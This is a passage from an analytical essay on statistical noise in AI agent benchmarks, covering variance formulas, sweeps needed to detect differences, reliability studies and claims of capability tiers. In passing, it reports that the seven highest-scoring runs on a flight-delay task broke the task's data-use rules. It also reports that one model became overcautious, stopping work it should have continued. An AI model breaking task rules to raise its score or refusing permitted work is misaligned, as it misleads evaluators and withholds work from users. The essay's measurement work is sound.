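| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
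| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten sweeps were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the setup. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two sweeps by the same agent will differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single sweep of each agent, and some of those improvements are probably due to chance.

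Results on individual tasks vary much more than the average does, because good and bad luck on hundreds of tasks mostly cancel out.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |

DeepSWE solved more than half of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% of them in all five. That is still about 30 times the share expected from an agent with the same 34.4% chance of solving each task.

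### Where the randomness comes from

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory every run of a task would be identical.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in scores for any of the six agents, and the spread was larger for four of them. Those increases may be due to chance, since a standard deviation estimated from ten sweeps is uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points under one scaffold and 15 under the other.

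Some randomness remains at temperature 0 because computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of operations depends on the batch size, the hardware and how the work is divided. These differences rarely matter, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

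One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. At the usual temperature, the median pair of DeepSWE runs under nano-agent diverged at the fifth token. At temperature 0, the median pair diverged at the 56th token, still within the first 1% of the run.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. A trivial difference in wording can therefore decide whether a run passes, though one example doesn't show how often this happens. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, but in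 most pairs both runs still pass or both fail.

The environment adds more variation, since a command may time out in one run and finish in another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six memory and processing power settings, ranging from a strict cap at the benchmark's recommended amounts for each task to no cap. Removing the cap cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

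Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Raising resources to three times the recommended amount barely changed the score, because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Raising them further increased the success rate by almost 4 percentage points but lowered the crash rate by only 1.6, so the extra resources were also helping the agent solve tasks. On one task, some models first install a large set of data-analysis packages. Under strict limits, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that codes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

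The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses, but did not measure this.

Averaging over more runs reduces random variation but not the effect of hardware. Ten sweeps on a small machine give a precise estimate only of how the agent does on a small machine. Two companies using different hardware could therefore report scores several points apart for the same model, however many runs each made. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

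### Predicting the spread between sweeps

One run at task i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is again the agent's chance of success. When runs at different tasks are independent, their variances add up. The score is the sum of N results divided by N, and dividing by N divides the variance by N². So, for one sweep of a fixed set of tasks:

standard deviation = √(E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / N)

The numerator is the within-task variance. Averaging over k sweeps divides the standard deviation by √k.

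We can check the formula on the two agents with published pass@5 and pass^5 figures. For each agent, we fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how probabilities are spread out, to its three success rates. The fit implies a within-task variance of about 0.093 for DeepSWE under R2E-Gym and 0.066 for Devstral-2 under nano-agent. With 500 tasks, the formula then predicts standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.1 points, and the observed values were 1.5 and 1.1.

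That agreement suggests the runs were close to independent. If a server problem had spoiled many tasks in the same sweep, the scores would have varied more than the formula predicts.

When only the average score p is known, a rule of thumb is that the within-task variance is half of p(1 − p). The rule follows from a particular beta distribution, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found to describe many benchmarks well. For the twelve setups above, it predicts an average standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 1.3 observed.

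When each task has several runs, estimating run-to-run variation from the variance within each task is much more reliable than comparing the total scores of a few sweeps. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made five sweeps of 50 computer-use tasks. It always got full credit on 42 tasks, never got it on six, and failed each of the other two once. Its average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. These figures are consistent only if both failures fell in the same sweep. If they had fallen in different sweeps, the standard deviation would have been 1.1 points. The task-by-task estimate is 1.3 points in either case.

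Only two of those 50 tasks contributed any noise. In *AgentLens* (2026), a weaker model, GLM-5.1, had mixed results over five runs on 16 of 32 test cases. Since stable tasks add no noise, a tester can save runs by repeating mainly the unstable ones. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) used early runs to predict which tasks would be noisy and gave those tasks more runs. This cut the variance of the benchmark average by 13% to 34% compared with running every task equally often. But the budgets were 8 to 64 runs per task, which is more than is practical for most tests of long tasks.

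### The choice of tasks adds more error

The formula above describes how much an agent's score would change if it took the same benchmark again. People usually want to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, and the tasks in the benchmark are only a sample of those. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance for that question. With N tasks drawn independently and k runs at each:

variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / N

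Adding runs shrinks only the second term. The table shows the standard error (the typical size of the error in the score) for DeepSWE under R2E-Gym.

| Runs per task | Error for these 500 tasks | Error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 points |

The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report correspond to the middle column. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench for publishing this type of error bar because it doesn't include the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

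Treating repeated runs as new tasks is a worse mistake. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Counting the 400 results as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

Lowering the temperature does not help with this error either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score is then the same on every run, but it is no better as a guide to other questions, and it is worse than an average over many runs at the normal temperature.

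Benchmark tasks often come in related groups, which makes them less informative than the same number of unrelated tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as unrelated.

Milletarì and Kundu group tasks into *scenarios*, which are settings with their own tools, such as retail or banking. Each task has several runs. The variance formula applies again one level up, with scenarios in place of tasks and tasks in place of runs.

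They apply the framework to a benchmark with five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each. The model Qwen-3.8-27b's scores ranged from 46% in consulting to 64% in retail, with an average of 51.8%. The error in that average depends on what it should represent. The table is calculated from their published figures, assuming 20 runs per task.

| What the 51.8% is meant to describe | Standard error |
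|---|---|
| These tasks | 0.4 points |
| Other tasks in these five scenarios | 1.5 points |
| Other business scenarios | 3.3 points |

The last figure is rough because it is based on only five scenarios. But a company whose line of business isn't among those five should use it rather than the 0.4.

On the same benchmark, extra training raised the model's score by 14.5 points in banking and 3.9 points in retail, with stated standard errors of 1.2 and 0.8. Run-to-run noise alone would produce errors of that size, so the stated errors appear to leave out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. The banking gain is large enough to remain clear with a larger standard error, but the retail gain is less certain than it looks.

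### Detecting a 3-point difference

Suppose two agents differ by Δ points on a benchmark, and each one's score has a standard deviation of σ between sweeps. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many sweeps each agent needs for a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time:

sweeps per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 16σ² / Δ²

With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 3, the formula gives 16 × 2.25 / 9 = 4 sweeps per agent. Detecting a 2-point difference takes nine sweeps per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of sweeps needed. With only one sweep per agent, the test would detect a real 3-point difference 29% of the time, and the worse agent would score higher 8% of the time.

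Four sweeps are enough only for a claim about those 500 tasks. For tasks in general, the calculation must allow for the fact that one agent's advantage varies from task to task. Let D be the variance of that advantage, and let w_A and w_B be the two agents' within-task variances. If both agents attempt the same tasks:

variance of the difference = (D + (w_A + w_B) / k) / N

Using the same tasks helps because tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for others, which keeps D small. In comparisons of two models on a mathematics benchmark, Wang found that the choice of questions typically caused less than half as much error as run-to-run noise.

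The next table shows the chance of detecting a real 3-point difference, assuming that the agents' advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 22 points (consistent with Wang's result) and that σ is 1.5 for a 500-task sweep.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs per agent | On these tasks | On similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 29% | 25% |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 81% | 54% |
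| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 81% | 73% |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 99% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 99% | 98% |

For a claim about similar tasks, attempting 2,000 tasks once each is slightly better than attempting 500 tasks ten times each, and takes less than half as many runs. For a fixed total of N × k runs, the formula gives the same noise from the runs however they are divided among tasks, but D / N shrinks as tasks are added.

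The case for adding tasks instead of runs assumes that more tasks of the same quality are free. Extra runs make more sense when tasks are expensive to write, when the claim is only about the tasks already in the benchmark, or when the aim is to measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task.

The number of tasks needed to compare agents varies by benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) removed tasks from public benchmarks and checked whether comparisons between agents led to the same conclusions. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

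### Why long-task suites are the noisiest

Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because small early differences have more time to grow. They did not test this, and it need not always hold for pass-or-fail results. An agent that nearly always fails a very long task gives steadier results than one that passes a short task half the time.

Scores on long tasks are noisy mainly because there are so few of them. The table applies the formulas to an agent with a 50% success rate and a within-task variance of 0.11, which is roughly what a 1.5-point spread on SWE-bench implies.

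| Suite | Tasks | Spread between sweeps | Error for similar tasks, one run each | Error for similar tasks, six runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 3.5 points | 5.3 points | 4.2 points |
| METR's tasks of 8 hours or more | 31 | 6.0 points | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| METR's original tasks of 1 to 4 hours | 14 | 8.9 points | 13 points | 11 points |

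Even with METR's usual six runs per task, the error on its longest tasks is about four times the error on SWE-bench.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide a typical example in *ORAgentBench*. Their 107 tasks involve planning problems such as routing and scheduling, and an agent has 45 minutes for each. They tested 14 agents and ran all but one of them through the set of tasks only once. The top two scored 35.5% and 34.6%, a difference of one task.

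They also made three sweeps with one agent, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It averaged 13.7% on the 34 hard tasks, solving 11 of them at least once but only one all three times. Across the whole benchmark, it solved 33 tasks in some sweeps but not others, which implies a standard deviation of 3.1 points for the score from one sweep. If two agents were this variable and each ran a single sweep, their scores would have to differ by about 9 points for the usual statistical test to distinguish them.

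Repeating the runs makes scores more reliable, but long runs are expensive. Detecting a 3-point difference on a fixed set of tasks takes about 1,900 runs per agent, which means running each task four times if there are 500 tasks, or 62 times if there are 31. Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at gotree cost $251. At that price per run, the total would be about $480,000 per agent.

Wang suggests that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each task will need to provide more information than a pass or fail. But even a finer score does not guarantee a clear result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single machine-learning task with a continuous score. In each run, the agent could use up to 40 experiments to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranked a late flight as more likely to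 be delayed than a punctual one. They combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times.

Among runs that followed the task's rules, the six agents' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while a typical agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents that used the same model by averaging three runs of each, and the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Telling two scaffolds on the same model apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Choosing the best run would also have been misleading, because the seven highest-scoring runs all broke the rules on how the program could use data.

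## Do more capable models give more consistent results?

A more capable model gives more consistent results on tasks it solves reliably, but less consistent ones on tasks it is only starting to solve. This is because an agent that succeeds at a task with probability p has an outcome variance of p(1 − p), and two independent runs have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Chance of success | Variance | Chance that two runs disagree |
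|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2% |

When a model's success rate on a hard task rises from 1% to 50%, the outcome of each run becomes much harder to predict. If a later model reaches 99%, its outcomes are as predictable as they were at 1%. GPT-5 shows the first part of this pattern on the hardest GAIA questions, where its results varied more within tasks than GPT-4o's. Longer tasks lower an agent's success rate, which takes it through the same pattern in reverse. In HORIZON, GPT-5-mini's robot plans were hardest to predict at the second of the four task lengths, where 41% succeeded.

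A benchmark contains tasks at every stage of this rise and fall. On METR's logistic curve with a typical slope of 0.8, success falls from 80% to 20% as tasks get 32 times longer. Results are unpredictable for tasks in this range, which runs from 11 minutes to nearly 6 hours for an agent with a one-hour time horizon and from about 5 hours to about 150 hours for an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

If a suite has equally many tasks in each doubling of length, a better model with the same slope β has as much variance between runs as a worse one, but on longer tasks. A task with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and the success curve's steepness against the natural logarithm of task length is β times that variance. The curve falls from 1 to 0 in total, so the variance summed over log task length is 1/β, whatever the horizon. The better model's overall consistency improves once the suite runs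 out of tasks that are hard for it.

The success rate on a task of typical difficulty rises from 20% to 80% over five doublings of the time horizon, which take 18 months at the pace in METR's November update. The rise is probably faster for any single task, since the curve is flatter partly because tasks of the same length differ.

### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest test of this question comes from Princeton University, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and the airline tasks in τ-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them,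 leaving 26. Their protocol called for five runs per task, at temperature 0 for models that allow it.

They measured three kinds of consistency, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Outcome consistency** is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.
- **Trajectory consistency** compares the agent's actions between runs. One version compares how often each type of action appears. The other compares the order of the actions, by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another.
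- **Resource consistency** compares cost, time and similar quantities between runs. If they typically vary by 30% around their average, the score is about 0.74.

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness (whether the agent copes with faults and rephrased instructions) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results).

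Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists each agent's average over the two benchmarks, and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the GAIA results, so the τ-bench results can be found by subtraction. The table ranks the 15 agents by success rate on each benchmark and gives the average results for each group of five.

| | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Types of action | Order of actions | Resources |
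|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, weakest five | 26% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GAIA, middle five | 44% | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GAIA, strongest five | 72% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| τ-bench, weakest five | 39% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| τ-bench, middle five | 69% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench, strongest five | 82% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On GAIA, outcome consistency falls and then rises as models become more capable, as expected from the arithmetic. On τ-bench, the weakest and middle groups are about equally consistent, and the strongest group is clearly more consistent. The τ-bench scores are noisy, since an agent's score changes by about 0.03 when the results on a single task go from unanimous to mixed.

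Agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. On GAIA, the strongest agents reach the same outcome more often than the middle group does, but their sequences of actions are no more alike from run to run. This variation makes an agent harder to audit but may also help it get around an obstacle, so whether it matters depends on the work.

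The effect of success rates also appears across GAIA's three difficulty levels. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily as the questions got harder, although Rabanser and colleagues note that one might expect results to vary most on the medium level. A steady rise or fall is what should happen when an agent's success rates stay on one side of 50%. A strong agent gets closer to 50% on harder questions and becomes less consistent, while a weak agent moves further below 50% and becomes more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak agents.

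### Has reliability really stood still?

The overall reliability score makes progress look slow partly because it starts high. The oldest of the 15 models, Claude 3 Haiku, answered 13% of GAIA questions correctly but still scored 0.69 for reliability. It failed consistently, and consistent failure counts toward the score. Its robustness score was 0.86, because robustness compares an agent's success under difficult conditions with its normal success, however low that is.

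The highest GAIA reliability score was 0.85, from an agent that got 69% of the questions right. Claude 3 Haiku's reliability score was 0.69. The best agent's shortfall from a perfect reliability score was therefore half as large as Haiku's (0.15 instead of 0.31), while its failure rate was 64% lower. Reliability improved less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than the rise from 0.69 to 0.85 suggests. However, comparing the oldest model with the best one overstates progress. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

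In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reject a straight-line projection of the trend, which would bring agents to full reliability in three years. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

τ-bench offers a longer view. GPT-4o's pass@1 of 61% and pass^8 of 25% on the retail tasks date from 2024. In the Princeton study, the most successful agent on the airline tasks had a success rate of about 85% and an outcome consistency of about 0.90, which implies mixed results on three or four of the 26 tasks. The two results are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Princeton removed the faulty ones. An agent with an 85% success rate can still do much better over eight attempts than GPT-4o did, and one with mixed results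 on so few tasks very probably would.

An agent can pass a task with a wrong answer key only by making the same mistake, so faulty tasks tend to produce consistent failures. Removing them removes those failures, which may be why Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates rose on the corrected airline tasks but consistency did not reliably improve.

### Consistency and accuracy are not independent

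Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy. For outcome consistency, that cannot be strictly true. Expanding the square gives

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

so outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the within-task variance. The average of a set of squares is also never less than the square of their average. If p̄ is the agent's overall success rate, then

outcome consistency ≥ (2p̄ − 1)²

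This minimum is only 0.04 at a success rate of 60% and 0.36 at 80%, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so an agent that becomes accurate enough must also become consistent. For comparison, 11 of the 15 agents averaged less than 0.81 over the two benchmarks. The minimum is the same when the success and failure rates are swapped, so an agent that succeeds 5% of the time also scores at least 0.81.

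The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent is automatically consistent, but call the point "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from perfect. This is mostly fair at the success rates they measured. Two agents on GAIA with success rates of 63% and 69% had outcome consistencies of 0.60 and 0.84, so the consistency score clearly adds information beyond the success rate. Similarly, DeepSWE and Devstral-2 had within-task variances of 0.093 and 0.066 on SWE-bench, although their success rates were almost equally far from 50%. However, the minimum consistency implied by a success rate starts to matter well before that rate reaches 100%, and the best agents on some of these benchmarks already succeed about 80% of the time.

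An error in the first version of the measure had hidden this link. To remove the effect of accuracy, the original formula divided the variance of a task's runs by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. For pass-or-fail results, these two quantities differ only by a correction for the small number of runs, so with five runs their ratio was 1.25 whenever the results were mixed. The formula subtracted this ratio from 1 and set the negative answer to zero, so every task with mixed results scored zero.

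Every task with mixed results therefore scored zero, and the measure was simply the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result. The blog post's range of 30% to 75% comes from that version. Four outside readers noticed the mistake. The corrected formula gives a task with four successes in five runs 0.36 instead of 0, but it divides by the same constant for every task, which drops the intended adjustment for accuracy.

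The ICC, the between-task share of the total variance, adjusts for the success rate. In the Princeton data it averages about 0.67, 0.66 and 0.74 for the weakest, middle and strongest groups of agents on GAIA, and about 0.6, 0.6 and 0.73 on τ-bench. These values are somewhat too high because each task had few runs. The pattern suggests that the strongest agents are a little more consistent than expected from their success rates alone.

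### Successes become easier to repeat

An agent that always fails gets the same outcome consistency score as one that always succeeds. Claude 3 Haiku and the most accurate agent on GAIA both scored 0.84, though Haiku's success rate was 13% and the other agent's was 79%. Users would instead want to know whether an agent that succeeds at a task will succeed again on the next run.

The published figures are enough to estimate that. The within-task variance is (1 − outcome consistency) / 4, multiplied by 5/4 to correct for having only five runs. Dividing this variance by the success rate gives the chance that a run fails after a successful one, and dividing it by the failure rate gives the chance that a run succeeds after a failed one.

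| Agent on GAIA | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Success after a success | Success after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 0.84 | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.58 | 60% | 20% |
| A mid-range agent | 55% | 0.76 | 86% | 17% |
| The most accurate agent | 79% | 0.84 | 94% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 scores much lower than Claude 3 Haiku on outcome consistency, but the two models are about equally likely to solve a question again after solving it once. The most accurate agent would repeat 94% of its successes. So outcome consistency can stay flat even if users can rely much more on agents to repeat their successes.

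Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but smaller models also fail more tasks on every run, which raises their consistency even if they work the same way as larger models. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives an outcome consistency of 0.80 at a 60% success rate, and its *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives 0.76 at 21%. The smaller model is not more consistent on these tasks, where it succeeds a little more often than on others. Comparing models of different sizes on tasks where they have the same success rate would separate the two explanations.

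Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others in the study, but they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

### Do capable models fail more erratically?

Failures change too. The last column of the table rises from 6% to 24%, so the most accurate agent's failures are the least repeatable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies this side of the question. It divides a model's error into two parts:

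error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The paper, which is about how advanced AI might go wrong, uses the term *error-incoherence* for variance's share of the total error. A model whose errors are mostly bias consistently pursues the wrong objective, while the failures of a model whose errors are mostly variance are more like industrial accidents. The title comes from a 2023 proposal by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In support, the paper reports that in a synthetic environment, variance becomes the larger part of the error as models get larger.

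On pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence has a simple form. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure the error as the squared distance from 1. For a task with success probability p, the average error is the failure rate, 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherent share is therefore

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. Every improvement therefore makes the remaining failures look more erratic, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time cannot be failing consistently. Across many tasks, error-incoherence is the within-task variance divided by the failure rate, which equals the chance that a run succeeds after an earlier run of the same task failed. The GAIA table thus already shows error-incoherence rising from 6% to 24%.

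A rise in error-incoherence on pass-or-fail tasks is therefore weak evidence that capability itself makes models erratic. Stronger evidence requires either holding difficulty constant, as *The Hot Mess of AI* does in part of its analysis, or measuring more than whether the model passed.

On multiple-choice questions, error can be split into bias and variance even when a model is never right, because it can be wrong in different ways. Suppose a model never picks the right answer out of four options. If it always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If it picks each of the three wrong options a third of the time, a third of its squared error is variance (counting each option as a separate 0-or-1 score). Pass-or-fail grading would give both models the same score. For the same reason, we can't tell from success rates on long tasks whether an agent that always fails keeps making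 the same mistake.

### The same wrong turn every time

*DMAIC-Bench* does record how agents fail. Its 97 tasks are modelled on industrial quality-control projects. The agent analyses data in stages and has to check at each stage whether the next analysis is valid. If a measuring instrument is unreliable, for example, the agent should stop or take another route. A run succeeds only if the agent follows the whole correct route. The benchmark covers 13 models from six developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and each model attempts every task three times.

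The models solved 23% to 37% of tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3) and 10% to 29% in all three (pass^3). If a model had the same chance of success on every task, a pass@3 of 37% would imply a pass^3 of only 0.3%. The models repeated far more of their successes than that assumption predicts, but still fell well short of repeating them all.

The benchmark included pairs of matching decision points, where the evidence allowed the agent to continue in one version but not in the other. Agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they could continue, but 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. No model got above 25% in the second case, even though the models' overall scores ranged widely.

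On 18 of the tasks, the agent had to switch to a different analysis. In 216 of 234 first attempts, it went on to compute measures of process performance after its own charts had shown that the process was too unstable for them. Only six attempts followed the correct procedure to the end. Eleven of the 13 models had no task in this group that they solved on all three attempts (pass^3), and the best result was two tasks out of 18.

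Most of these errors come from bias, and capable models make them too. Running the agent again would help little, because it would probably make the same mistake. Changing the instructions made a much bigger difference for GPT-6 Astra. When told that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, it raised its rate of correct stops and detours from 23% to 79%. It also became too cautious, and its rate of correctly continuing fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models all stayed below 50% on decisions to stop or detour.

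## Do models fall into distinct capability tiers?

People who compare agents often sort their underlying models into tiers, such as "frontier" and "mid-tier". Anyone can divide a ranked list into groups, so the labels are harmless as shorthand. The tiers are distinct only if models within each tier get similar results and there is a clear gap between one tier and the next. If so, a company choosing an agent for long tasks could choose by tier and ignore smaller differences between models.

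The scores of any ten models will always have gaps somewhere, just as the heights of ten strangers will. A gap is evidence of tiers only if it remains when researchers test many models of intermediate capability. It should also separate the same models on other benchmarks and measures.

### The claim for two tiers

The main claim comes from Khanal and colleagues, who sorted their 396 tasks into four groups by how long they take a human: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (2 hours or more). Each group has 33 software engineering tasks, 33 web research tasks and 33 document processing tasks. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted each task three times under each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs. The table gives pass@1 under the simpler scaffold.

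| | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 53% | 63% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 44% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 48% | 22% | 34% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
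| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 9% | 2% | 8% |

Khanal and colleagues call the first three models a frontier cluster and treat GLM-4.5 Air as a borderline member. They also stress that rankings change with task length. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on short tasks to fourth on very long ones, but its lead on short tasks was only one point, well within the margin of error. The change is clearer for Qwen3 30B, which was level with Llama 3.3 70B on short tasks but 20 points behind it on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues write that Llama 3.3 70B climbs to third or fourth place, but their published rates put it seventh on short tasks and sixth on very long ones.

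None of these changes moved a model between the top four and the bottom six, which is some evidence for tiers. Scores on the medium tasks also have two gaps, of 30 and 32 points. If the scores of the eight models between the best and the worst had been spread at random between those two, two gaps that wide would appear in one of the four columns only about 1% of the time.

However, those gaps divide the models into three groups rather than two, and they don't persist on longer tasks. The widest gap is never immediately below the top four models, whatever the task length.

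| | Gap between 4th and 5th place | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 points | 28 points (9th to 10th) |
| Medium | 30 points | 32 points (8th to 9th) |
| Long | 16 points | 18 points (5th to 6th) |
| Very long | 11 points | 26 points (8th to 9th) |

On the long and very long tasks combined, the widest gap between adjacently ranked models is 18 points. If the models were placed at random between the best and worst, the widest gap would average about 25 points, so the models are, if anything, more evenly spread than they would be by chance.

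The top group also changes with the kind of work. The next table covers the long and very long tasks.

| | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier cluster | 75–82% | 79–81% | 84–94% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 77% | 50% | 91% |
| Mistral 24B | 70% | 46% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 68% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 65% | 60% |

Software engineering has the widest gap in the study, 48 points, but Mistral 24B is above it. In web research, GLM-4.5 Air ranks below two models from the supposed lower tier. The ranking also depends on the scaffold. Under the second scaffold, which lets the agent save notes and shows them to it on every turn, Kimi K2.5's average partial-credit score on the longer tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.71, slightly below GLM-4.5 Air's 0.73.

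Some of the gaps come from which models the researchers happened to test. They had planned to include Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, but the provider could not serve them, so they used MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 instead. Epoch AI scores the two Llama models at 131 and 133 on its Capabilities Index and their replacements at 147 and 148, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The substitution therefore removed two models from the middle of the range and added two at the top. Khanal and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning in both Qwen3 models, which probably lowered the middle of the table further.

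### What the variance ratio measures

The study's most distinctive evidence for tiers is its Variance Amplification Factor. Khanal and colleagues calculated each model's success rate on each task. The factor is the variance of these rates across the long and very long tasks divided by their variance across the short and medium ones. It was at least 2.37 for four models and at most 1.26 for the other six. The researchers describe this as a clean split and call a high factor a "capability signature".

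The factor turns out to depend mainly on the pass rates. With three runs per task, the variance of the measured success rates is

p̄(1 − p̄) × [ICC + (1 − ICC)/3]

where p̄ is the average success rate and ICC is the between-task share of the total variance. If the ICC is the same for shorter and longer tasks, the part in brackets cancels when one variance is divided by the other. What remains is the ratio of p̄(1 − p̄) on longer tasks to p̄(1 − p̄) on shorter ones. For GLM-4.5 Air, that is (0.727 × 0.273) / (0.907 × 0.093), or 2.35, and the reported factor is 2.37. The table repeats the calculation for every model.

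| | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks | Reported factor (95% interval) | From pass rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 (1.53–5.24) | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 (1.44–4.44) | 2.24 |
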